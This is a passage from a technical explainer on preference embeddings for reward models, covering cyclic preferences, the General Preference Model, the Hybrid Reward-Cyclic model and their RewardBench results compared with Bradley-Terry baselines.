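With one plane, the softmax gate always outputs 1, and every embedding lies on a circle of radius 1. An angle $\theta$ then describes a response completely, its embedding is $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and the raw score simplifies to

$$u(i\succ j)=\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

A response beats everything less than half a turn behind it (counting anticlockwise as forwards) and loses to everything less than half a turn ahead. The win is clearest at a quarter turn. Put A at 0°, B at 240° and C at 120°:

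| Comparison | Lead of the first response | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 120° | 0.87 |
| B over C | 120° | 0.87 |
| C over A | 120° | 0.87 |

A leads B by 120° because 0° is also 360°. Each response wins one comparison and loses one, all by the same amount.

The three scores add up to 2.6. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this total the cycle sum, which is zero for any scalar reward. In a plane, the cycle sum is twice the area of the triangle that the three embeddings form, so scores add along a chain only if the three points lie on a straight line. If the centre of the circle lies inside the triangle, the preferences form a cycle.

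Moving B to the opposite side of the circle, from 240° to 60°, turns this cycle into a ranking. Both of B's comparisons reverse, so C at 120° beats B at 60°, and B beats A at 0°. C still beats A, and all three raw scores are still 0.87. A one-plane model can therefore fit a three-way cycle exactly as well as it fits a ranking of three.

Longer cycles also fit on the circle. Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings their model learned for cycles of three, four and five responses. If the responses are evenly spaced, four of them sit 90° apart, so each beats the next with a raw score of 1 and ties with the one opposite. Five sit 72° apart, so each beats the next with a score of 0.95 and the one after that with 0.59. Even spacing on one circle therefore also fixes the scores between responses that aren't adjacent. People might have a cyclic preference among four responses and still firmly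 prefer one of two opposite responses, which this arrangement can't express.

### The temperature

A raw score can't exceed 1, because the embeddings have unit length and the gate's weights sum to 1. As log-odds, a score of 1 means a probability of only 73%, and the scores of 0.87 in the cycle mean 70%. A model with this ceiling could never learn that nearly everybody prefers a correct answer to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the raw score by a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, which they chose on a validation set. The preference score, in log-odds, becomes

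$$s(i\succ j\mid x)=\frac{u(i\succ j\mid x)}{\tau},\qquad P(i\succ j\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(i\succ j\mid x)\big).$$

Scores now run up to 10, a probability of 99.995%. Each comparison in the cycle has a score of 8.7, or 99.98%.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. If a share $P_{\mathcal D}$ of annotators prefers response $w$ to response $l$, the loss for that pair is

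$$\mathcal{L}=-P_{\mathcal D}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(w\succ l)}{\tau}\right)-(1-P_{\mathcal D})\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{u(w\succ l)}{\tau}\right).$$

When the data record only the winner of each pair, $P_{\mathcal D}$ is 1 and the second term vanishes. The remaining term is the loss of a scalar reward model with $u/\tau$ in place of the difference of rewards, so developers can train both models on the same pairs.

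When embeddings have unit length, three responses on a single circle can beat one another in a cycle by equal margins only if they are 120° apart. At a temperature of 0.1, a one-plane model can therefore represent an evenly balanced cycle with majorities of 99.98%, but not Condorcet's cycle, whose majorities are two-thirds. A two-thirds majority has a log-odds of 0.69 and so needs a raw score of 0.069, much lower than the score that 120° spacing produces.

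A second plane solves this. Suppose the gate gives each plane a weight of 0.5. In the first plane, the three embeddings keep their angles but have a length of only 0.4. In the second, they all point the same way with a length of 0.92, which brings the total length back to 1. Identical directions contribute nothing to a comparison, so the second plane only supplies the length that normalisation requires. Each raw score comes from the first plane and is $0.5\times0.4\times0.4\times0.87$, or 0.069.

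### Where Bradley-Terry fits in

Zhang and colleagues present the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of theirs. Take one plane, leave out the normalisation, and give each response the embedding $(1,r_i)$, a constant followed by its reward. (Their version has the reward first, which matches their other sign convention.) Then

$$u(i\succ j)=r_i\cdot 1-1\cdot r_j=r_i-r_j.$$

All these embeddings lie on one vertical line. Any triangle between them has no area, every cycle sum is zero, and the scores add.

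The trained models scale each embedding to unit length, so embeddings in a single plane lie on a circle. An exact Bradley-Terry model needs them to lie on a straight line, which meets a circle in at most two points, so these embeddings cannot exactly represent three different rewards. If they all lie within half a circle, the preferences still form a ranking, because the response further forward along the arc wins each comparison. But the score for the first response over the third no longer equals the sum of the scores for the first over the second and the second over the third. The table shows this for three evenly spaced responses at a temperature of 0.1, with scores in log-odds.

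| Angle between neighbours | Score between neighbours | Best over worst | Best over worst if scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30° | 5.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 60° | 8.7 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 80° | 9.8 | 3.4 | 19.7 |

The difference hardly matters for ordinary majorities, because neighbours with a 73% majority are less than 6° apart, and an arc that short is nearly straight. The model behaves strangely over a wide arc, as in the last row, where the best response is less likely to beat the worst response than to beat the middle one. This happens because the ranking extends so far around the circle that its two ends are close to meeting.

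A second plane also removes this restriction. The responses can lie on a straight line in the first plane, while the second contains each embedding's remaining length, with all responses pointing the same way there. The model then reproduces Bradley-Terry exactly as long as the best and worst responses differ by less than 10 in log-odds. A scalar reward has no such limit, but a difference of 10 already means odds of 22,000 to 1.

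Letting embeddings differ in length also allows the model to fit preferences that are transitive but not additive. In the earlier example, the Bradley-Terry fit put response B, its spoiled copy C and a different answer A in the wrong order, but one plane can match all three shares. B goes at 90° and C at 0° with equal lengths, and A at 135° with about a tenth of their length. A then beats both, but only narrowly because its embedding is so short, while B beats C by a wide margin. In a normalised model, A would put most of its length into a second plane. When lengths can differ, any three preference scores fit in one plane, whether or not they form a cycle.

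### Testing the gate and the unit length

Normalisation makes the embedding less flexible, but Zhang and colleagues use it to keep training stable and to keep the scores bounded, as their convergence proof requires. To test the gate and the normalisation, they also trained models without one or both. Their results give the following average RewardBench accuracies across the four embedding sizes.

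| Version | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and unit length | 81.0% | 91.7% |
| Gate only | 81.6% | 90.5% |
| Unit length only | 80.5% | 90.9% |
| Neither | 81.0% | 91.1% |

Zhang and colleagues write that normalisation "consistently improves models with scale gates". This holds for Llama at all four sizes, but for Gemma, normalisation made the gated model worse at three of the four sizes. The differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs. The two-coordinate models give a rough estimate of that variation. If they used the softmax gate in the published code, the gate always output 1 and removing it changed nothing, yet accuracy with and without it differs by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Neither the gate nor normalisation has a clear effect on accuracy for Gemma. For Llama, the full version with both is probably better, though the evidence is one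 run per setting.

### Any set of scores, at a price

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough planes, such a model can express any pairwise preferences among $n$ responses to one prompt. For any table of scores $S_{ij}$ between the responses with $S_{ij}=-S_{ji}$, there are $n$ vectors, with $2n$ coordinates each, whose comparisons reproduce the whole table.

The proof is a construction. Give every response a plane of its own, so that there are $n$ planes. The embedding of response $i$ has a first coordinate of 1 in plane $i$ and of 0 in all the others. Its second coordinate in each plane $l$ is $S_{il}/2$, half its score against the response that owns that plane. When $i$ meets $j$, all the products vanish except in planes $i$ and $j$:

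$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}^{\succ}\mathbf{v}_j=\tfrac12 S_{ij}\cdot 1-1\cdot\tfrac12 S_{ji}=\tfrac12 S_{ij}+\tfrac12 S_{ij}=S_{ij}.$$

Each response's embedding lists its results against all the others. The construction is correct because it records every result, but it does not summarise them. The number of coordinates also grows with the number of responses. A second theorem in the paper halves that number by splitting the table of results into independent rotations, but it still grows. In general, the vectors need as many coordinates as the rank of the table, which can be ten for ten responses.

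The trained models have two to eight coordinates for every prompt, however many responses there are. They are low-rank approximations, and the theorem doesn't cover them once there are more than a few responses. For ten responses, the table extends the earlier count of free scores to preference embeddings, assuming the vectors can have any length.

| Model | Scores it can choose freely, of 45 |
|---|---|
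| Scalar reward | 9 |
| 2 coordinates | 17 |
| 4 coordinates | 30 |
| 6 coordinates | 39 |
| 8 coordinates | 44 |
| 10 coordinates | 45 |

Eight coordinates come close to full freedom for ten responses. For 100 responses, which have 4,950 scores between them, they can choose 764 freely.

Getting the winners right is easier than matching every score. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir, 2021) uses the same operator to study which tournaments, or complete records of which item beats which, a fixed number of coordinates can represent. Two coordinates can represent a tournament exactly when, for every item, the items it beats form a ranking and so do the items that beat it. The circle shows why this condition is necessary, since everything an item beats lies in the half circle behind it, and items within a half circle cannot form a cycle. Two coordinates therefore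 can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. Four coordinates can't represent every tournament of 12 items, and Rajkumar and colleagues suspect that they already fail for some tournament of eight. Representing every tournament of $n$ items takes at least $\sqrt n$ coordinates.

These are worst cases, and real data may be much simpler. Rajkumar and colleagues also examined 114 tournaments from real data, including election votes and preferences among types of sushi and cars, with 5 to 23 items each. Two coordinates were enough for 76 of them. For the others with up to nine items, the method in their proof needed four or six. The 76 include any tournament that was simply a ranking, so the figure is weak evidence of how common cycles are. But it suggests that the General Preference Model's small embeddings may be less restrictive than the worst cases imply, at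 least for representing which item in each pair is preferred.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the true preferences come from a low-rank skew-symmetric matrix. This is a much weaker assumption than a scalar reward, but it would still need to be checked against people's actual preferences.

The expressiveness theorem guarantees only that suitable vectors exist for a known table of scores. A trained model has to produce those vectors from the text of each response, for prompts it has never seen, and no theorem of this kind guarantees that it will.

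### One pass per response

The model computes each response's embedding independently of the other responses, so comparing $K$ responses takes $K$ runs of the network. The same runs produce the gate's weights, and each comparison then takes only a handful of multiplications. Zhang and colleagues count these runs when they give the complexity as $O(K)$, the same as for a scalar reward model. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of $K$, but they take negligible compute.

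With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs. A pair-input model needs 4,950 runs of the network, or 9,900 if it reads every pair in both orders, and each run covers two responses. The General Preference Model needs 100 runs, one per response. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run of a 2.5-billion-parameter model on 500 tokens takes about 2.5 trillion operations. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of embeddings, with six coordinates each, takes about 70,000 operations.

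If only averages matter, even the comparisons are mostly unnecessary. The raw score is linear in each embedding, so the average score of response $i$ against a whole group equals its score against the group's average embedding:

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}^{\succ}\mathbf{v}_j=\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}^{\succ}\bigg(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{v}_j\bigg).$$

The gate's weights don't change this, because they are the same for every response to the prompt. General Preference Optimization, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the average score to determine which responses to make more likely.

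### Older versions of the idea

In the 1980s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of choice that compares two options with a single function of both, instead of assigning each a utility. The function is positive if the first option is preferable, changes sign when the options are swapped, and is linear in each option when the options are lotteries. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the function is the difference between the two options' utilities. Umer and colleagues describe the General Preference Model as this kind of function with learned embeddings.

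Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims brought a similar formula to machine learning in 2016 to predict the results of matches. Their model gives each player two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. In one version, a player's advantage is the inner product of its blade and the opponent's chest, minus the inner product of the opponent's blade and its chest. This is the General Preference Model's raw score without the gate, if the blade contains the second coordinate of every plane and the chest contains the first. Chen and Joachims learned the vectors from past matches, so a new player had no vectors until it had played. The main advance by Zhang and colleagues is to compute the vectors from text, which lets their model embed a response that nobody has compared with anything.

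Another line of research began with Elo ratings. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo rating in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) and demonstrated it on versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In this system, as *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) sets it out, each player $i$ has an ordinary rating $r_i$ and a vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ of $2k$ numbers. The log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

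$$r_i-r_j+\mathbf{c}_i^{\top}\,\Omega\,\mathbf{c}_j,$$

where $\Omega$ is made of the same two-by-two blocks, up to a sign. The ratings carry the ranking and the vectors carry the cycles. With $k=0$ the system is plain Elo. In 2019 Balduzzi and colleagues extended the analysis to players described by continuous parameters, and Zhang and colleagues borrow from that work the name "disc game" for a contest that takes place in one plane. Bertrand and colleagues later dropped the separate rating and split the whole table of log-odds into such planes, leaving the first plane to capture most of the ranking.

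The General Preference Model also lacks a separate rating, so it has no built-in tendency to rank. If embeddings point in independent random directions, a quarter of all triples form a cycle, regardless of the number of planes. This is the same rate as if each preference were decided by a coin flip. It arises because each embedding is as likely as its opposite, and reversing embeddings in a triple can produce four equally likely patterns, of which one is a cycle and three are rankings. The AI judges discussed earlier produced cycles far less often, so a General Preference Model has to learn from its data most of the order that is built into a scalar model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restores the separate rating for language models.

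## Can one embedding hold a clear winner and a cycle at once?

Huang and colleagues restore the separate rating because they suspect that people's preferences are mostly a ranking, with some cycles inside it. They use the board game Stratego as an analogy. A higher-ranking piece beats a lower-ranking one, so the marshal beats the miner, but the miner defuses the mine and the mine destroys the marshal. Similarly, they suggest, people might agree that a truthful response is better than a false one and still have cyclic preferences among truthful responses that differ in style or brevity. If this hypothesis is right, a preference model needs to represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it, which a General Preference Model (GPM) with too few coordinates can't do.

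### One plane is too small

In a single plane, a response beats the responses in the half circle behind it. If W beats A, B and C, any two of them are less than half a turn apart, so the one closer in angle to W beats the other. A, B and C are therefore ranked by their angle from W and can't form a cycle. Changing the lengths of the embeddings doesn't change this, because only the angles determine which response wins.

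In the evenly spaced cycle, A is at 0°, C at 120° and B at 240°. These three embeddings add up to zero, so the scores of any fourth response against them also add up to zero, and it cannot beat all three. At 90°, for example, W scores 1 against A but −0.5 against both B and C.

The same argument in reverse shows that no response can lose to all three responses in the cycle. This limit is more damaging in practice, because every prompt has gibberish responses that lose to any sensible answer. A GPM with two coordinates can therefore represent a cycle among sensible answers only if it rates gibberish at least as good as one of them.

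Rajkumar and colleagues proved a condition for two coordinates that concerns only which item wins each comparison, not by how much. It implies that any set of preferences that doesn't fit in one plane must contain a three-way cycle and a fourth item that beats all three or loses to all three. A third of the real tournaments they examined did not fit, so all of those contained the pattern that worries Huang and colleagues.

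### A second plane makes room

The first half of Theorem 4.7, the central theoretical claim of Huang and colleagues, states that a GPM can represent a cycle together with a clear winner if and only if it has more than one plane. They prove the two-plane case by construction. The members of the cycle are spaced at equal angles in the first plane and all point the same way in the second. The winner has zero length in the first plane, so it takes no part in the cycle. In the second plane it is a quarter turn ahead of the others, so it beats them all equally.

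Adding a clear winner to the four-coordinate embedding of Condorcet's cycle requires little change. The three responses in the cycle already point the same way in the second plane, only to fill up their unit length, and a winner can use that shared component to beat them all. With the same gate weights and temperature as before, the winner beats each of the three with 99% probability, while the majorities in the cycle remain two-thirds.

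However, unit-length embeddings have to divide their length between the planes, so a stronger cycle leaves less for the winner. The table applies to a gate weight of 0.5 for each plane and a temperature of 0.1.

| Majority on each side of the cycle | Winner's majority over each member |
|---|---|
| 67% | 99% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 95% | 94% |
| 98% | 83% |

A gate that weighted the planes unequally could improve the last row somewhat. Only very lopsided cycles substantially weaken the preference for the winner.

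### The claim about more planes

The second half of Theorem 4.7 goes further and states that for any fixed number of planes $d$, there is a cycle that no embedding can represent alongside a clear winner. If this were true of ordinary cycles, some of them would still rule out a winner however many planes were added.

The proof doesn't establish it. Huang and colleagues place $n$ responses at equal angles around the circle and give each response the same point in every plane. The scores of a would-be winner against these responses then follow a sine wave around the circle, which averages zero, so the newcomer can't beat them all. This is correct for that particular embedding, but the theorem is about every embedding. The score between two members of the cycle is

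$$\sum_{m=1}^{d}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)=d\,\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i),$$

A single plane can produce these scores (in the sign convention of Huang and colleagues) if the vectors are $\sqrt d$ times as long, which leaves the second plane free for the winner. The first half of the proof embeds this same cycle, apart from the constant factor $d$, together with a winner. Five years earlier, Rajkumar and colleagues had correctly stated that ruling out a winner requires showing that no embedding of the pattern leaves room for one.

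Whether the claim itself is true depends on the meaning of "cycle". Huang and colleagues define a cycle as a ring in which $A_1$ beats $A_2$, $A_2$ beats $A_3$, and so on until $A_n$ beats $A_1$. If only those $n$ comparisons matter, the claim is false for two or more planes, because the construction above works for a ring of any length.

The claim is true, for a different reason, if the model also has to get every other comparison among the $n$ responses right. Reversing a response's vector reverses all its comparisons. Given any complete record of wins and any response A, reversing the vectors of all the responses that beat A therefore produces a record in which A beats everyone. Comparisons between two reversed responses don't change, and neither does the number of coordinates. So if some record of wins needs more coordinates than a model has, a record with a clear winner does too. Such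 records exist for any fixed number of coordinates, because the number needed in the worst case grows with the number of responses.

The 12-item tournament that four coordinates can't represent is of this kind. Rajkumar and colleagues start with 11 items, arranged so that each beats five others and, for any two items, exactly two others lose to both. They then add a twelfth item that beats all 11. Human preferences seem unlikely to be this symmetrical.

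The limit therefore applies only while the number of coordinates stays fixed. If a model can represent a set of preferences, adding one plane always lets it represent a winner too, by the same construction. Developers can choose the number of planes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes simplified GPMs with 16 coordinates, built on a language model of only 1.5 billion parameters. An extra plane for Gemma-2B adds about 4,000 weights to the embedding head.

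The objection is still serious for models with two coordinates, but it is mild for larger ones. Even if a model can represent a winner, training may not find the right embedding. Huang and colleagues also argue that a model should keep the ranking and the cycles separate.

### A ranking and a remainder

Any skew-symmetric score splits into a ranking and a remainder. Let $f(i)$ be the average score of response $i$ against a population of responses, and write

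$$s(i\succ j)=\underbrace{f(i)-f(j)}_{\text{ranking}}+\underbrace{c(i,j)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The first part is a scalar reward model, with the average score as the reward. The second part, $c(i,j)$, is the remainder. Averaging both sides over all $j$ turns the left side into $f(i)$. On the right, $f(j)$ averages to zero because every win for one response is an equal loss for another, which leaves $f(i)$ plus the average of $c(i,j)$. The remainder therefore averages to zero for every response, so whatever a response gains in it against some opponents, it loses against others. No other split into a reward difference and a remainder has this property.

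*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives such a split for finite sets of items. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends it to players described by continuous parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Huang and colleagues apply that extended version to response embeddings.

In the simplest case, the split separates the winner from the cycle exactly. Suppose W beats A, B and C with a score of 2 each, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with a score of 1 each. Averaged over all four responses, including each response's zero against itself, W gets 1.5 and the others get −0.5. W's average is 2 higher than each of the others, which matches its three wins, so the ranking accounts for those wins and the remainder is the cycle.

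But the remainder is not always a cycle in people's preferences, although Huang and colleagues call it the cyclic component. Take again the response B, its spoiled copy C and the different answer A, where 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. In log-odds:

| Comparison | Score | Ranking part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
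| C over A | −0.20 | −1.18 | 0.98 |

The remainder is a perfect cycle, but the majority preferences are not cyclic, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The ranking part puts B above A, as the Bradley-Terry fit did. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also notes that preferences can have cyclic components and still be transitive. A large remainder shows that scores don't add, which is a much weaker finding than people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

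Some of the cyclic part may be noise rather than preference. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) applies the same kind of split to crowd workers' comparisons, treats the cyclic part as mainly noise and outliers, and proposes using it to find the outliers.

The split between the ranking and the remainder also depends on how common each kind of response is. In a pure cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 1. If the three are equally common, each averages zero and there is no ranking. If half the responses are like B and a quarter each are like A and C, then A averages 0.25, B averages 0 and C averages −0.25. This creates a ranking with A first because A beats the most common kind of response, even though nobody's preferences have changed. During training, a policy keeps changing which responses are common, so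 the split changes too.

### The hybrid model

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) of Huang and colleagues builds the two parts into the network. One language model reads the prompt and the response, and three small output layers share its hidden states:

- a reward head, which outputs one number and clips it to a fixed range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$
- an embedding head, which outputs a preference embedding of unit length, as in a GPM
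- a gate, which reads only the prompt and weights the planes

The score adds a reward difference to a GPM score $u$, with fixed weights $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$s_{\mathrm{HRC}}(i\succ j)\;\propto\; C_1\,(r_i-r_j)+C_2\,u(i\succ j).$$

Training uses the same loss and temperature as for a GPM, and each response still needs only one run of the network.

A clear winner now needs only a high enough reward. In the evenly spaced cycle, W at 90° had scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With both weights at 1, a reward lead of 1 raises these to 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so W beats all three with a single plane. But it can't beat them all equally, because its embedding must have unit length and so can't be at the centre of the circle.

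Huang and colleagues claim that a large reward preserves the winner however complex the cycle is. But clipping limits any reward lead to $2\delta$, so the claim holds only if $2\delta C_1$ is larger than the biggest deficit the GPM term can produce. The embedding also still has to represent the cycle, and HRC has no more capacity for this than a GPM with the same number of planes.

HRC is also closer to a plain GPM than its name suggests. Since Bradley-Terry is a special case of a one-plane GPM, the reward head amounts to an extra plane, as Huang and colleagues point out. In that plane, one coordinate is fixed and the unit-length rule doesn't apply. HRC's advantage over a plain GPM with one extra plane is mainly a shortcut for learning a ranking.

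### How separate are the two parts?

For the GPM term to be a pure remainder, its average over the population has to be zero for every response. That average equals the response's score against the mean embedding $\mathbf m$, so it is zero for every response if $\mathbf m$ is zero. Huang and colleagues assume that the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, which would make the mean zero. Nothing in the architecture or the loss enforces this. They present unit length as a way to secure the condition, but unit-length embeddings can all point the same way.

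They measured the mean embedding for the HRC with one plane on Gemma-2B and found it was about $(0.13,-0.51)$. Its length is 0.53, on a scale where 0 means perfectly balanced and 1 means that every embedding is identical, so the embeddings are far from balanced.

The "cyclic" term therefore contains a second reward. A response's average score in that term is $0.53\sin(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathbf m})$, where $\theta_{\mathbf m}$ is the direction of the mean. Responses a quarter turn ahead of the mean score 0.53 on average against the population, and those a quarter turn behind score −0.53. At a temperature of 0.1, with the gate and $C_2$ both at 1, these scores shift the log-odds by about 5 in either direction, which could easily decide a comparison.

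The figure appears to be an average over many prompts. If so, it probably understates the problem, because the split has to hold for each prompt separately, and mean embeddings that point in different directions for different prompts partly cancel when averaged. The typical length of the mean embedding for a single prompt would then be at least 0.53.

One can repair the split after training. Writing each embedding as the mean plus a deviation, $\mathbf v_i=\mathbf m+\mathbf w_i$, and the GPM's operator as $\mathbf R$, gives

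$$\mathbf v_i^{\top}\mathbf R\,\mathbf v_j=\big(\mathbf v_i^{\top}\mathbf R\,\mathbf m-\mathbf v_j^{\top}\mathbf R\,\mathbf m\big)+\mathbf w_i^{\top}\mathbf R\,\mathbf w_j .$$

The bracketed term is a difference of two scalars, so it is part of the reward. The remainder averages to zero. With a gate, the same calculation works for each prompt if one samples enough responses to estimate the mean.

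Huang and colleagues concede that the GPM term may carry some ranking, but reply that HRC still scores higher than a GPM on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test. That is a fair defence of HRC as a predictor, but it doesn't support their description of its parts as explicitly disentangled. Disentanglement matters to anyone who wants to interpret the parts or treat them differently, as their own training method does when it gives the reward extra weight and the GPM term less weight in early rounds.

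### A constructed test

Huang and colleagues also tested the two models on preferences built to contain both a winner and a cycle. They constructed three-way cycles from the UltraFeedback ratings, much as Zhang and colleagues had, then added a fourth response that beat the other three on all the criteria they selected. Each prompt thus had six comparisons, three involving the winner and three forming the cycle.

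Accuracy rose in two stages. It first went from about 50% to about 75%, the expected accuracy of a model that gets the winner's three comparisons right and guesses the other three. It then rose towards 100% as the model learned the cycle. HRC, with either one or two planes in addition to its reward, finished the first stage sooner than a GPM with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

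The half-circle argument explains why the two-coordinate model failed. Such a model can get at most five of the six comparisons right, or 83%, which is no better than a scalar reward. The comparison with four coordinates is more informative, because a GPM of that size can represent a winner and a cycle exactly. HRC with one plane did better with only three outputs per response, so its advantage must come from how easily training finds the solution. The size of that advantage is unknown, because Huang and colleagues report no learning curves or final accuracies for the separate models, and no sample sizes or repeated runs. The four-coordinate GPM may have fallen well short of the solution or only needed longer to reach it.

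## Do preference embeddings predict choices better than scalar rewards?

On the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues constructed to have cyclic preferences, a General Preference Model (GPM) reached 100% accuracy, while the Bradley-Terry reward models, which are scalar, scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. No scalar model could score above about two-thirds on these datasets.

So training can find embeddings that fit a cycle, but these datasets hardly test whether a GPM predicts choices it hasn't seen. They are small, training went over them 50 times, and Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training dataset, though with different pairs. The Bradley-Terry scores suggest that the training and test pairs had a lot in common. A scalar model that has learned A over B and B over C must predict A over C, so if every test pair had completed a cycle (C over A), the scalar models would have got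 nearly all of them wrong. On three of the datasets, they got more than 60% right.

For ordinary preferences, researchers compare reward models on benchmarks whose right answers somebody has checked.

### Two benchmarks without cycles

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The better one wins for a reason that people can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. A scalar model is right when it gives the better response the higher reward, and a GPM is right when its preference score for the better response is positive. Guessing gets 50%. The prompts fall into four categories:

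- Chat (358 prompts) mostly pairs a strong chatbot's answer with a weak one's.
- Chat Hard (456) has subtler differences, including pairs that researchers wrote to fool AI judges.
- Safety (740) covers refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code or mathematics with incorrect versions.

The official score also includes some older preference datasets at half weight. The GPM comparisons leave these out and average the four categories equally, which changes the scores slightly. ArmoRM's, for example, rises from 89.0 to 90.8. Equal weighting also makes each Chat prompt count about four times as much as a Reasoning prompt.

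*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the first RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions that people had asked chatbots. The final score is the average of six equally weighted domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the response stays on topic) and Ties.

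Ties consists of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model must rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. The official score also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among correct ones, because a strong preference for "red" over "green" would be arbitrary.

Neither benchmark contains a cycle, so a scalar model could score perfectly on both, including Ties, by giving every correct answer a reward of 1 and every incorrect answer 0. The ability to represent cycles can even lower a GPM's accuracy, because its scores for four responses may form a cycle in which the correct one loses to at least one wrong answer. Higher accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore not direct evidence that people's preferences are cyclic or that a GPM has captured such cycles.

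### The first comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models and GPMs from two language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used two passes over about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a developer of reward models. The RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
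| Gemma-2B, GPM, 2 coordinates | 77.37 | 73.46 | 85.00 | 85.50 | 80.33 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM, 4 coordinates | 78.77 | 72.59 | 85.54 | 84.82 | 80.43 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM, 6 coordinates | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM, 8 coordinates | 78.49 | 74.34 | 84.19 | 86.95 | 81.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley-Terry | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM, 2 coordinates | 91.62 | 88.38 | 90.68 | 94.82 | 91.37 |
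| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM, 4 coordinates | 93.30 | 86.18 | 91.22 | 95.69 | 91.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM, 6 coordinates | 91.90 | 87.50 | 91.62 | 96.40 | 91.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM, 8 coordinates | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

The best GPM beats the Bradley-Terry model's average score by 7.44 points on Gemma and 1.34 on Llama, but the Bradley-Terry model has the highest Safety score on Gemma and the highest Reasoning score on Llama. On Llama, 1.26 of the 1.34 points come from Chat, where the eight-coordinate GPM got 18 more prompts right than the Bradley-Terry model. Those 18 prompts have a large effect because Chat has the fewest prompts of any category but makes up a quarter of the average.

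A more expressive model should have little advantage on Chat, because a single scale of quality should be enough to judge its pairs. They include GPT-4-Turbo against the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and answers rated 10 against answers rated 1. The Bradley-Terry version of Gemma-2B scored only 67%, while all of the top 20 open models that Lambert and colleagues listed scored above 81%. Those models are all larger than Gemma-2B, but 67% is still strikingly low, and the size of the GPM's lead depends on that low score.

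### The baseline in a second set of runs

Huang and colleagues trained the same models again for their paper on the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). Their code builds on the published GPM code, so their results are only a partly independent check. They used version 0.2 of Skywork's 80,000 pairs, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The table compares average RewardBench accuracies for the models both teams trained.

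| Model | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM, 2 coordinates | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM, 4 coordinates | 80.43 | 80.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley-Terry | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM, 2 coordinates | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM, 4 coordinates | 91.60 | 91.08 |

Five of the six averages moved by less than 0.7 points. The sixth, for the Bradley-Terry model on Gemma, rose by almost five points, with its Chat score rising from 67.32% to 81.56%, so the GPM's lead on Gemma at these two sizes shrank from about 5.5 points to about 1.1. The largest reported gain for preference embeddings therefore seems to come mostly from a weak baseline.

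The temperature may explain the weakness. Zhang and colleagues list their temperature of 0.1 only among the GPM's settings, and the Bradley-Terry loss they give doesn't include one. Huang and colleagues divided every model's scores, including the Bradley-Terry model's, by 0.1. In principle this makes no difference, since a reward model without the division can learn rewards ten times as large. But at a fixed learning rate, the division makes each update move the log-odds about ten times as far, which could matter a good deal in a short training run.

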